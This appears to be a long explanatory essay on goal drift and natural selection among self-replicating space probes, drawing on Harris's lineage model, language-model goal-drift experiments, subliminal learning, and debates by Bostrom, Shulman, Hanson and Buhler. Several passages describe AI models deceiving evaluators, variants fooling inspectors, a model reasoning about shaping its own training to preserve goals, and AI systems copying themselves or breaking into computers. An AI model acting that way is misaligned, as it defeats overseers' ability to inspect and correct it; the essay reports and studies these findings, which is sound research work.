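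A program's exponent can never be lower than that of any of its descendants, because everything a descendant achieves also counts towards the program's lineage. At least where all the exponents exist, evolution then works by eliminating branches whose exponents have fallen below that of the original program. Such a branch may flourish for a while, but its share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing.

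The selection advantage s in the simple two-type formula can therefore mislead when applied to goal drift. A variant might grow 1% faster than the faithful lineage for 300 generations, then redesign itself badly and grow 1% slower from then on. It loses by Harris's measure, the lineage exponent, because that describes a process that never ends. But settlement of a finite region must end. If it ended after those 300 generations, the variant would have grown about 20 times as much as the faithful lineage, and its later failure would not affect which lineage held the galaxies.

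### Locked copies

Harris next looks for conditions that force fitness upwards. One possibility is that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a successor as fit as itself. This guarantees that the population's long-run growth is at least η times the highest fitness of any reachable program, but average fitness can still rise and fall forever.

A stronger condition, called η-locking, requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. If fitness has an upper limit, η-locking makes mean fitness converge to the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

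The proof compares two growth rates. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and at least one successor in ten is a locked copy. Locked copies of any program with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 in every generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9, while fitter unlocked programs multiply by at most 1.8, because at least a tenth of their successors are locked. The fit locked copies therefore take over. The same argument works for every threshold between 1.9 and 2, so the mean fitness must approach 2. The chance of locking must have the same minimum everywhere on the tree, since otherwise the fittest programs might be the ones that hardly ever lock.

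If fitness has no upper limit, new programs can keep appearing that are so fit they outnumber all earlier ones, even though most of their own offspring are useless. A large part of the population may then have zero fitness while mean fitness grows without bound. The fitness of probes should be bounded, because a star system has limited material for building successors.

Locking a probe's design preserves its goals, but a welfare-producing civilisation that locks its probes too early can lose ground to fitter variants. By the theorem, selection favours the fittest designs, whatever their goals. If the civilisation locks its probes at a fitness of 1.90 and a variant that is still redesigning itself reaches 1.95 before locking, the variant gains 2.6% on the faithful probes in every generation, and its altered goals are permanent. The civilisation would do better to finish most of the redesign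 at home, where it can examine each new version, and to lock the probes once there is little left to improve.

### Deception as part of fitness

In one application of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of a part that comes from real capability and a part that comes from skill at deceiving the humans who hand out computing power. Harris assumes that programs inherit the two independently, so that deceptive programs are neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, the population then approaches the maximum of both, because total fitness converges, by the theorem, on its highest reachable value, and it can't reach that value while deception is below its maximum.

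Harris's suggested remedy is to base reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still learn to exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing from deceiving people. Harris also warns that if one badly misaligned program could do unlimited harm, the expected outcome could be disastrous even when nearly all programs are close to maximum fitness.

In this simplified model, programs do not communicate, form coalitions, merge their designs or adjust their strategy to what other programs or humans are doing.

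### When no human allocates the resources

No one can ration computing power to probes in distant galaxies, but the theorems do not require rationing. Harris notes that the mathematics works however fitness arises, so fitness can be the number of working successors a probe leaves. Mean fitness may still fall for lack of competitors, lineage exponents still cannot rise from parent to descendant, and η-locking still leads to the highest reachable fitness.

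Harris's practical advice applies less well, because it relies on humans to design a fitness function that rewards what they value, and nobody can do that in deep space. Reproduction there depends on an objective criterion, as Harris recommends, but the criterion is success at making more probes, which is the Locusts' only goal. Probes would gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators. But if faithful probes inspected one another, a variant that could fool the inspectors would leave more successors than one they caught, so selection could again favour deception.

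Some of the model's assumptions also fit AI systems in a data centre better than probes. A program's fitness in the model is a fixed number, but a probe's growth depends on whether it has empty star systems ahead or is surrounded by occupied ones. The model also tracks expected numbers, so a successor with a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing is always present in some tiny quantity, though in a real fleet it would probably never appear. The theorems describe limits after endless generations and don't show how quickly a population approaches them, so they are almost no help in predicting drift in a civilisation that launches directly at distant galaxies and needs only two or three stages of replication.

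### Goal drift in language model agents

Experiments on language models give some idea of how learning or redesign can change a goal. We cannot derive mathematically how often this happens.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal during a long task. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio for a fictional firm, with written instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Stocks that served one goal were bad for the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news articles and emails that pushed them towards the opposite goal but never ordered them to switch. The researchers compared each agent's purchases under this pressure with those it made without it. An agent that put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its goal without pressure, and 60% under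 pressure, would have a drift score of 0.2.

All four models drifted. When the instructions just stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

Drift was harder to prevent when an agent first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making money to fund later environmental work, and then return to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps. At worst, it was slightly slow to sell the old ones. In general, agents were more likely to keep holdings that no longer served their goal than to buy new ones that violated it.

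To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues filled the agent's memory with a single repeated token. This had little effect, so distance from the original instructions alone was not the cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents imitate their own past actions, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

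A probe might likewise spend millions of years on the temporary goal of expansion before turning to welfare, as Shulman's Eudaimonians plan to do. The experiment shows how the habit of pursuing a means could displace the end. It also supports the point that a goal can change while its text stays the same, because the agents had access to their original instructions throughout.

Later models drifted much less in the same trading simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All except GPT-4o mini, which they kept for comparison, showed practically no drift over 30 steps under pressure.

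The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. The written goal had not changed, but each successor could read the record of its predecessor's actions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which had drifted on its own, continued in the predecessor's direction. Several models that reason before they answer recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. In a longer test with a temporary goal that lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps afterwards. Other models invested new money correctly but left the old investments in place.

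An agent's record of past behaviour can also keep it pursuing an old goal after its instructions change. In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions after 15 steps, replacing the goal of profit with low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude switched to the new goal.

Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles inheritance between probes. A successor that reads its parent's logs could learn its goals from the parent's actions instead of the instructions, and a single lapse could then pass to later generations. The fresh copies that Finnveden and colleagues would consult avoid this danger only if their briefing does not teach them the parent's habits.

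None of these scores is an estimate of μ. The goals were a few sentences in a prompt, and clearing the agent's memory would have removed all the drift. The agents did not reproduce, and the researchers chose the pressures to make the agents fail. Arike and colleagues caution that goals acquired in training might behave differently.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training one model on another's output creates a more lasting form of inheritance. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out any visible reference to the trait, then train a "student" version of the original model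 on 10,000 of these exchanges. They then ask the student 50 open questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often it names cats.

According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Students only sometimes acquire the trait, and those that do may reply with cat puns as well as name the animal.

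*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Probes in one lineage would usually meet that condition. If a parent trained its successor on data it had generated itself, a changed preference could pass to the successor even though an inspector who read all the data would see only numbers. The original goals could pass on in the same way, so subliminal learning helps both faithful lineages and variants keep their goals across generations.

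A successor might inherit a goal close to its parent's but not identical to it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how often a student takes on a different trait from its teacher's, and finds that training often raises the probability of related traits too. Small shifts of this kind could add up over generations.

It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond today's training methods. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If that is right, parents that train their successors in other ways may not pass on traits like this. A fondness for cats is also much simpler than a plan that an agent must follow for a million years. A probe can copy its finished mind bit for bit without any training, so the problem arises only when it builds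 a successor with a different mind.

Models can also inherit behaviour because their developers build on what exists. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present language models will strongly influence that of later, more powerful ones, even though the developers describe their guidelines as provisional. A civilisation's early choices about its AI systems might therefore persist in the probes even if nobody meant them to last.

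### Models that think about their own training

An agent that knows it will change may try to influence the change. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research describe this in a language model their organisation was evaluating. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its present actions might become training material and make similar actions more likely in future models. Its reasoning sometimes took into account what kind of agent it wanted to be later. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test scenarios did not mention training.

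Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, the model seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, preserve its goals and act on them later. Their best guess is that the reasoning developed from the model's attempts to work out what would earn a reward during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model, whose outputs sometimes included requests that they be left out of training or given a negative reward.

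A probe that wanted to preserve its goals would take care over what its successor wanted, so redesign would cause less drift. But if a variant still appeared, it would guard its new goals just as carefully and might hide them from inspectors, making the error harder to reverse. The examples do not show how often models reason this way, or whether such reasoning has ever preserved a goal through training.

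Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework that separates and measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. For successors that learn this way, these measurements could eventually replace some of the guesswork about how training shifts goals.

### Is this natural selection?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, makes the best-known case that AI systems will evolve by natural selection. Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and favours altruism only in limited situations, which AI development does not offer. Competition between companies and between countries would weaken human safety measures and let natural selection shape AI systems. The most influential AI agents could therefore become selfish, although he allows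 that worldwide coordination might prevent this.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also vary, inherit their traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by deciding which ones have puppies. Similarly, developers decide which AI systems to release and which to abandon. The character of domesticated AI depends on what its breeders want, so it is not necessarily safe. An army, for example, could breed AI for killing.

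They add that competition need not favour dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become safer because passengers and regulators insist on safety. They make an exception for AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that the result could be a grave danger if such systems competed in a truly Darwinian way.

Probes that build their own successors around distant stars are feral in this sense. Another of Boudry and Friederich's arguments could still apply to these probes. They argue that an intelligent machine that redesigns itself would plan its evolution, and they see no reason why superintelligent AI would submit to blind selection. But they distinguish foresight in producing new designs from foresight in choosing which designs multiply, and consider the second kind more important. A probe has only the first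 kind, because it can decide what its successor will be like but not whether that successor will outgrow the descendants of another probe a thousand light years away. Unless the lineages coordinate, selection between them is blind, even if each one designs its offspring well.

Distance also makes probes more Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI companies borrow heavily from one another, which makes lines of descent less distinct and weakens natural selection. Probes in different galaxies could exchange designs only by signals that take millions of years to arrive, so a probe would inherit most of its design from its own ancestors.

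The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels reopened the dispute in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They separate "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They write that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, parasites that nobody had designed evolved in Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the paper, AI systems could evolve much faster than living things because they can pass on what they have learned and improve by design.

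Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that nearly all the current examples are cases of breeding. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, lets an agent reproduce only if it does well on tests that humans chose. Müller and his co-authors had objected that many users and companies now modify AI models, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry considers this breeding too, done by many people, as it was with medieval crops.

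In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt or broke into other computers to do so. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable criteria for deciding when a system is evolvable enough to need controls.

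A self-replicating probe would meet any such criterion from launch, so what selection would do afterwards matters more for it than the dispute over present-day AI. A reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and would rather lick people than bite them, because humans bred their ancestors. Probes would likewise start with the goals their makers gave them. Boudry believes a drive for dominance appears only if someone programs it in or if blind selection runs for thousands of generations. Probes that hop from star to star could go through that many generations before crossing the Milky Way.

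## What a concern for welfare costs a replicator

Variants that drop the goal of creating good lives will spread quickly only if dropping it lets them grow faster. Their selection advantage s depends on how much the concern for welfare slowed growth, which depends on the form that concern takes. A probe can have welfare as a goal, meaning that its goal system directs it to create good lives eventually, even if it is not creating any now. It can also contain welfare while it works, if the minds that run it are conscious and spend some of their time on things they enjoy. Storing the goal takes up memory, while the enjoyment uses time, energy and material that could have gone into making more probes.

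In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly separates labour, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value. The guard doesn't have to love the children. A probe could likewise work for the sake of happy people who won't exist for billions of years, without being happy itself.

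### Minds that keep only what pays

Bostrom's 2004 paper considers how minds that have welfare could be at a competitive disadvantage. Both of its scenarios involve uploads, which are human minds run on computers from detailed brain scans. In the first, the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that handle particular tasks, such as language or arithmetic, and to connect parts from different minds. Parts that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. An upload can then save money by renting a language module only when it needs one, and eventually by renting a module that makes its personal decisions. Some uploads would rather do their own thinking, but more efficient competitors gradually displace them.

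Competition among replicators could produce an economy that is richer and more complex than today's but has nobody conscious in it. Bostrom would call such a society uninhabited, in a sense. He compares its members to corporations, which are highly complex but matter only because they serve people who can feel.

In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but lose humour, love, games, art and friendship. These activities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least did them no great harm. In the future, the fittest way to live might be constant drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom's eudaemonic agents keep such pleasures, but they compete with fitness-maximisers, which do only what increases their numbers or resources.

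Bostrom thinks people can indulge in their pleasures today because evolution has not yet adapted them to modern conditions. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks, and few people do. Human reproduction is also slow, which has let economies grow faster than populations. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double within days. Without limits on copying, the population would grow until the average income was barely enough to live on, and any time spent on leisure would mean fewer copies.

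Apparently wasteful behaviour can help a competitor by advertising its qualities. A peacock with a large tail shows peahens that he is fit enough to carry it, and people may do the same by dancing or telling jokes. This offers some hope, but Bostrom doubts that it would protect what we value. Much of this display serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Uploads could also let an auditor inspect their minds directly, as lenders now check bank statements instead of judging a customer by his suit. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as the destruction of wealth at the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people.

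The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more optimistic about competition. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues that human values are not arbitrary, because they evolved through the same harsh competition for resources that produced all complex life. Competition therefore can't work against everything we value. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument, though, because friendship and play evolved under particular conditions, and uploads that buy and sell parts of their minds would live under very different ones.

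Even a life of drudgery might go well. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, expects colonists at the front to spend little on luxuries but still find value and happiness, because a hard life would seem normal to them. If so, a probe's crew could have some welfare without using extra resources. This possibility doesn't apply to the Mindless Outsourcers, who have no experiences.

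Bostrom offers both scenarios to undermine the belief that we can rely on evolution to lead somewhere good, not as predictions. He allows that roughly human-like minds might turn out to be the most efficient, in which case dropping consciousness would bring no advantage. But if leisure uses resources, the advantage of dropping it could be large. Suppose growth is proportional to the resources a probe invests, and a eudaemonic probe spends a tenth of its output on leisure. A variant that invests everything grows 1/0.9 times as fast, so s is about 11%. With an error rate of one in a million, such variants would equal the faithful probes in number after about 110 generations.

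### Replicators that shed what they did not need

*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) compares Bostrom's scenarios to an experiment in which a virus's genetic material lost almost everything that did not help it to multiply. The experiment, reported in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967), used RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature this RNA needs genes for the virus's protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. The researchers put it in a test tube with the finished enzyme and the chemical building blocks of RNA, so those genes were no longer needed. They moved a small sample into a fresh tube 74 times, and along the way they shortened the interval between transfers from 20 minutes to five, which favoured the molecules that copied fastest.

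RNA that could infect bacteria disappeared after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, the molecules had shrunk to 17% of their original length. The tube was producing RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight, which meant about 15 times as many new molecules in the same time. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of the virus's genes but kept the sequence that the copying enzyme recognises. Sotala writes that the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 over the 74 transfers. That overstates the loss, because 17% of 4,500 is about 765.

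Programs can lose functions too. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started the Tierra simulation with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. It multiplied in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, and when the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and most faulty. Random errors flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3% to 8% of the original program's copies contained an error.

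In Tierra, one flipped bit could make a program measure its length incorrectly as 45 instructions. It then produced an offspring without the copying procedure, which was in the second half of the program. The offspring could still reproduce because programs could run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it. These parasites spread until hosts became scarce, then died back because most could no longer find a copying procedure within reach.

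Other programs evolved in response. Some hosts with 79 instructions resisted the parasites, but a parasite with 51 instructions got past their resistance. When parasites tried to use the code of hyper-parasites, the hyper-parasites captured their processors. Later programs with 61 instructions could copy themselves only next to others of their kind, and cheats with 27 instructions exploited these groups. The smallest program to arise in Tierra had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*.

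A probe could lose its concern for welfare in the same way, but only if the concern slowed its copying. Qβ's genes made up most of its RNA, and longer molecules take longer to copy. In Tierra, Ray could control whether length was a disadvantage by changing how processor time depended on it. When small programs had the advantage, small parasites multiplied. When length made no difference, programs stayed near 80 instructions for a long time, then quickly grew to between 400 and 800. When Ray favoured large programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

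Shedding also requires frequent errors. *Protein engineering*, a recent review, attributes the rapid evolution of Spiegelman's RNA to the enzyme's high mutation rate. In later experiments with Tierra, programs shrank fastest when mutations affected one in four of them per generation. Probes that copied digital text and checked each copy would produce far fewer variants for selection to act on. A reader of Sotala's essay pointed out that Tierra's programs also differed from such probes because they had nothing to do except reproduce, and so had no value to lose.

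### The price of a goal for later

In reply to worries like Bostrom's, Shulman proposes that replicators expand first and produce welfare afterwards. Under this strategy, a Eudaimonian probe differs from a Locust probe only in carrying a directive to create good lives later, and the disadvantage from carrying that directive can be estimated in three steps.

A probe's AI, maps of distant galaxies and technical information could together take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman estimates that the directive might add a billionth to this. For a probe with one exabyte of data, that is a gigabyte, enough for about a thousand long books on what makes a life go well.

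The probe's engines, factory equipment and shielding against impacts could weigh orders of magnitude more than its data storage, so a billionth more data would slow the probe by much less than a billionth, perhaps a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, a distance that light covers in less than four days.

Collisions, nearby supernovas and uneven distances between stars would outweigh a gap that small. The expansion also ends before such a small disadvantage can add up.

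If a probe's growth falls by the same proportion as its speed, a variant without the directive has a selection advantage of about one in a trillion. The two-type formula then gives practically the same result as with no advantage, so variants would become more common only through new errors.

This conclusion doesn't depend on Shulman's exact figures. One reader of his post asked what would happen if welfare had no short description, and another thought that rich, happy lives would take more space to specify than simple pleasure. Shulman answered that choosing the goal is a separate problem, but that a civilisation able to build fast probes should be able to encode it. Suppose the probe stored the goal as a mind that could interpret it, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, and that this mind took up a petabyte, a thousandth of the probe's data. On Shulman's ratio of data to speed, the probe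 would lose about a millionth of its speed. That is a million times his estimate of the loss, but over 1,000 generations a variant without the mind would gain only 0.1% on the probes that kept it.

### When holding back becomes expensive

An agent needs few resources to hold a concern for welfare, but acting on it may take more. Carlsmith discusses the general idea behind Shulman's reply as the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On this assumption, agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do and differ only in how they eventually use the resources. A utilitarian and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips could expand in the same way. They could also agree not to waste resources on the race, because both need resources left to use at the end.

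Locusts will burn an entire galaxy if that gets them to the next one 1% faster, whereas an agent that wants to fill the galaxy with people would rather keep it. Suppose a faithful probe reserves 1% of every star system for people who will live there later, and that growth is proportional to the material used. A variant that uses everything then has a selection advantage of about 1%, which is ten billion times as large as the disadvantage of carrying the directive itself.

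The Eudaimonians would therefore also burn resources at first, whenever that increased the amount they could eventually turn into good lives. A star system settled early might have ten billion descendants. Burning it would be worthwhile if the extra speed raised the lineage's final holdings by more than one part in ten billion. A star system at the limit of the reachable universe has no descendants, so burning it would gain nothing.

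The two strategies differ in intermediate cases. If burning a system would win half a system elsewhere on average, the Locusts would burn it and the Eudaimonians would keep it. The Locusts would gain some territory, but the Eudaimonians would still create more good lives than if they had burned it too. The Eudaimonians would switch to welfare first in places too far behind the front to influence the race, and last at the edge of the reachable universe.

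One commenter (apparently Hanson, since Shulman's reply thanks "Robin") accepted this argument with conditions. He said that colonizers who control much of the front at the start can control much of the unburned resources at the end, but only if they compete as aggressively as everyone else and keep using each system for the race until it can hardly make a difference. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

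A lineage would give up far more by devoting a star system to good lives early on than by waiting until it has stopped growing. If the lineage doubles every generation, using one system this way with 30 generations of growth still ahead leaves it with about a billion fewer systems at the end. Once growth has stopped, the same use takes up only one system.

Bostrom considers a similar plan for an economy, in which eudaemonic agents invest first and enjoy the results later. He doubts that a free market would make it work. Stronger competitors might rob the eudaemonic agents, and their values might change while they waited. Each might also leave the others to pay. If a million people want eudaemonic agents to exist in the far future, each can spend their money on something else because one contribution makes hardly any difference. This last problem should be smaller for probes with the same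 goal, because each would count good lives anywhere as a success.

He also warns that some eudaemonic agents might survive a struggle with more efficient rivals only by suppressing their inclinations forever. Shulman's plan avoids permanent suppression because the race for empty space eventually ends.

### Whether the goal survives the wait

A probe that postpones welfare for billions of years must still have that goal and act on it when the time comes. Selection should not make probes less patient, because variants that start creating good lives too early build fewer probes and fall behind. Hanson argues that strategies that give up the race too easily become rare near the front for the same reason.

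Selection does not, however, remove variants that would switch too late or never, because they grow as fast as the faithful probes throughout the expansion. If the timing of the switch can mutate, errors that bring it forward will tend to die out while errors that delay it accumulate, so the average switch will come later and later. A variant that never switches gains an advantage only when the faithful probes stop expanding and start building homes. By then, most systems have owners, so its success depends on whether it can take occupied systems.

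An unused goal could also decay. Sotala mentions fish that lose their sight within a few thousand years of moving into dark caves. Losing eyes saves energy, and in the dark a mutation that damages them does no harm. If a directive slows a probe by only a trillionth, dropping it would save too little to matter, but damage could still accumulate unnoticed. The RNA experiment shows that a function nothing tests can disappear before its loss brings any obvious benefit. The RNA could no longer infect bacteria after four transfers, but Mills and colleagues saw the first dramatic rise in copying speed only between the eighth and ninth.

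A probe can check its directive for changes without acting on it, by including the directive in the checksum over its instructions. Unlike a strand of RNA, the probe also has a reason to protect its goal. The remaining danger is drift through learning, and a long wait gives the probe time to pick up habits like those that kept some of Arike and colleagues' trading agents from returning to their main goal.

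Protecting the goal may put a replicator at a much greater disadvantage than storing it. Carlsmith points out that agents who don't care what their descendants value needn't spend resources on preventing drift. A checksum requires few extra resources, and Locusts need one anyway to protect their factory plans. Restrictions on redesign could hold a replicator back much more. In the example based on Harris's model, the faithful probes lost 2.6% per generation by locking the design too early.

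The table uses the two-type formula to compare these disadvantages, with an error rate of one in a million. Only the first selection advantage comes from Shulman's estimates, and the others are illustrative.

| What the faithful probe gives up | Variant's selection advantage | Generations until variants draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for a short directive | one in a trillion | about 1,000,000 |
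| Memory for a mind that interprets the goal | one in a million | about 690,000 |
| 1% of each system, kept for later | 1% | about 920 |
| Further redesign | 2.6% | about 400 |
| A tenth of its output, spent on leisure | 11% | about 110 |

### Concerns that cannot wait

Postponement works for a goal about what to build at the end, but it is less useful if the goal also restricts what probes may do along the way, for example by forbidding them to lie or cause suffering.

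In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Jim Buhler argues that some values lead to more expansion than others, so the agents with the most resources will tend to have the values that favour expansion. This selection can occur between civilisations or within one, and Buhler expects it to be much stronger within one, unless the civilisation fixes its values early. He considers the thesis trivially true but is unsure how much difference it makes. Shulman's reply gives one reason to think the effect is small, because agents with very different values could all decide to colonise first and pursue their other aims later.

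In a later post, Buhler argues that this strategy works badly for agents who want to prevent suffering. He imagines two groups on the same planet that both value pleasure, but only one of them objects to suffering. That group has to weigh the good it could create against the suffering it might cause, while the other can expand without hesitation. He calls this the "upside-focused colonist curse", because the winners of the race would tend to care about creating good things and very little about suffering.

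A group concerned about suffering has to take some precautions early. It must decide before colonization whether to use programs that suffer, if they would be useful, and it must prepare for conflicts before it meets other agents. It also has more to fear from goal drift, because a goal system slightly different from one that promotes happiness could produce misery. Buhler adds that people who worry about suffering are often sceptical about colonizing space at all.

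A civilisation loses little by delaying its launch if it has no competitors. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, so a civilisation that spent a thousand years on these questions would lose roughly 3,000, less than a millionth of the 4.1 billion within range of probes at 99% of the speed of light. But if a less scrupulous group left the same planet immediately and travelled at the same speed, it would reach every system a thousand years earlier.

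Variants that arise after launch gain nothing by skipping such a delay, because it is already over. They gain only if avoiding suffering continues to put a probe at a disadvantage. Nobody knows whether control programs that cannot suffer make a probe grow more slowly, but if they slowed growth by 1%, a variant that used programs that can suffer would have a selection advantage of about 1%.

Readers of Buhler's posts gave several reasons to expect weak selection. One noted that the people now competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more eager to expand than average, and that strong selection needs many different agents competing over a long period. Buhler answered that the race into space has not begun. Another reader pointed out that very efficient engines would let even moderately expansionist civilisations travel at nearly the speed of light, leaving the most aggressive ones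 little room to go faster.

Values that seem to put a group at a disadvantage can also help it grow. A reader of the later post suggested that religious people put much effort into activities that do not directly help them survive, yet tend to have more children. Buhler replied that people in rich countries live in an unusual period when they can hold almost any values without much disadvantage. Another reader cited the physicist David Deutsch's view that a society needs tolerance and respect for truth to keep gaining knowledge. Such a society would correct its moral errors as well as its scientific ones, so societies that succeed in space might be more likely to care about suffering. That argument applies mainly while there is important knowledge left to gain, but in Hanson's model of the front, technology has almost stopped improving.

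How much avoiding suffering holds a civilisation back may depend on how many routes lead to the most advanced technology, which one of Buhler's readers compared to the summit of a mountain. If there are many paths up, a civilisation that refuses to create programs that suffer can take one that doesn't require them. If every path requires them, civilisations that refuse will never reach the summit, and those that accept could conquer them.

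## Selection for speed at the edge of settlement

A lineage that reserves part of every star system for good lives expands a little more slowly than one that reserves nothing. Even a small difference in speed can decide who gets the empty systems at the colonization front, because each goes to the first arrival. In Hanson's 1998 paper, the standard model of this race, the colonists at the front are the ones that move fastest, whatever everyone else is like. Some astronomers had expected selection to favour peaceful civilisations instead. Michael Papagiannis, for example, argued that only those that gave up material growth would survive, so the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

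### What the model assumes

In the model, colonists' values differ or can mutate, and each colony can act independently. Without such differences, the front would just reflect the plans of whoever launched the first probes. Colonization must also have continued for many generations, long enough for faster lineages to get ahead of slower ones. Hanson cites a 1984 computer simulation by William Bainbridge in which this kind of selection appeared even over fairly small distances.

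In Hanson's model, technology no longer improves, so nobody can start late and overtake the front with a better engine. Hanson finds this assumption plausible once civilisations know the laws of physics well and have explored a very wide range of designs. In the basic version, all oases offer the same resources, and probes fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases, so they have many targets to choose from.

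Nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed oases, but on a mailing list in 2000, Hal Finney questioned whether a race would follow. He suggested that the agency in charge of colonization could lock certain principles into its daughter colonies, since intelligent beings would be designing them for a purpose. Hanson compared the colonists to firms that would all profit from an agreement to keep prices high. Such agreements usually collapse, however clever the firms are, because each firm can gain by secretly charging less. Similarly, a few "sooners" might set out ahead of the official colonists and leave for the next system before the police arrived. To stop them, the agency would have to project force farther and faster than colonists can spread, which Hanson found hard to imagine.

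Accurate copying addresses part of this objection. An agency whose probes never changed their goals would produce no sooners, but it could still face sooners launched by others.

### Why only one probe in each launch succeeds

Let x be the distance a probe flies, v its speed and T the length of a generation, from one landing to the next. The flight takes x/v years, which leaves T − x/v years for the probe to stop, grow a colony and prepare the next launch. R(T − x/v) is the amount of resources the colony has left by then, after building its launching facility. C is the amount of resources needed to build each probe, which depends on the probe's speed and its hardness, meaning how well it survives damage in flight. The colony can therefore launch R/C probes.

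Dust, cosmic rays and internal failures destroy many of them on the way. A is the number of probes a colony has to launch for one to arrive on average, and it rises with distance. The expected number of arrivals per colony, which Hanson calls generational growth, is

G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A)

A lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. The colonists at the front are those whose choices of distance, timing, speed and hardness

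maximise x/T subject to G ≥ 1

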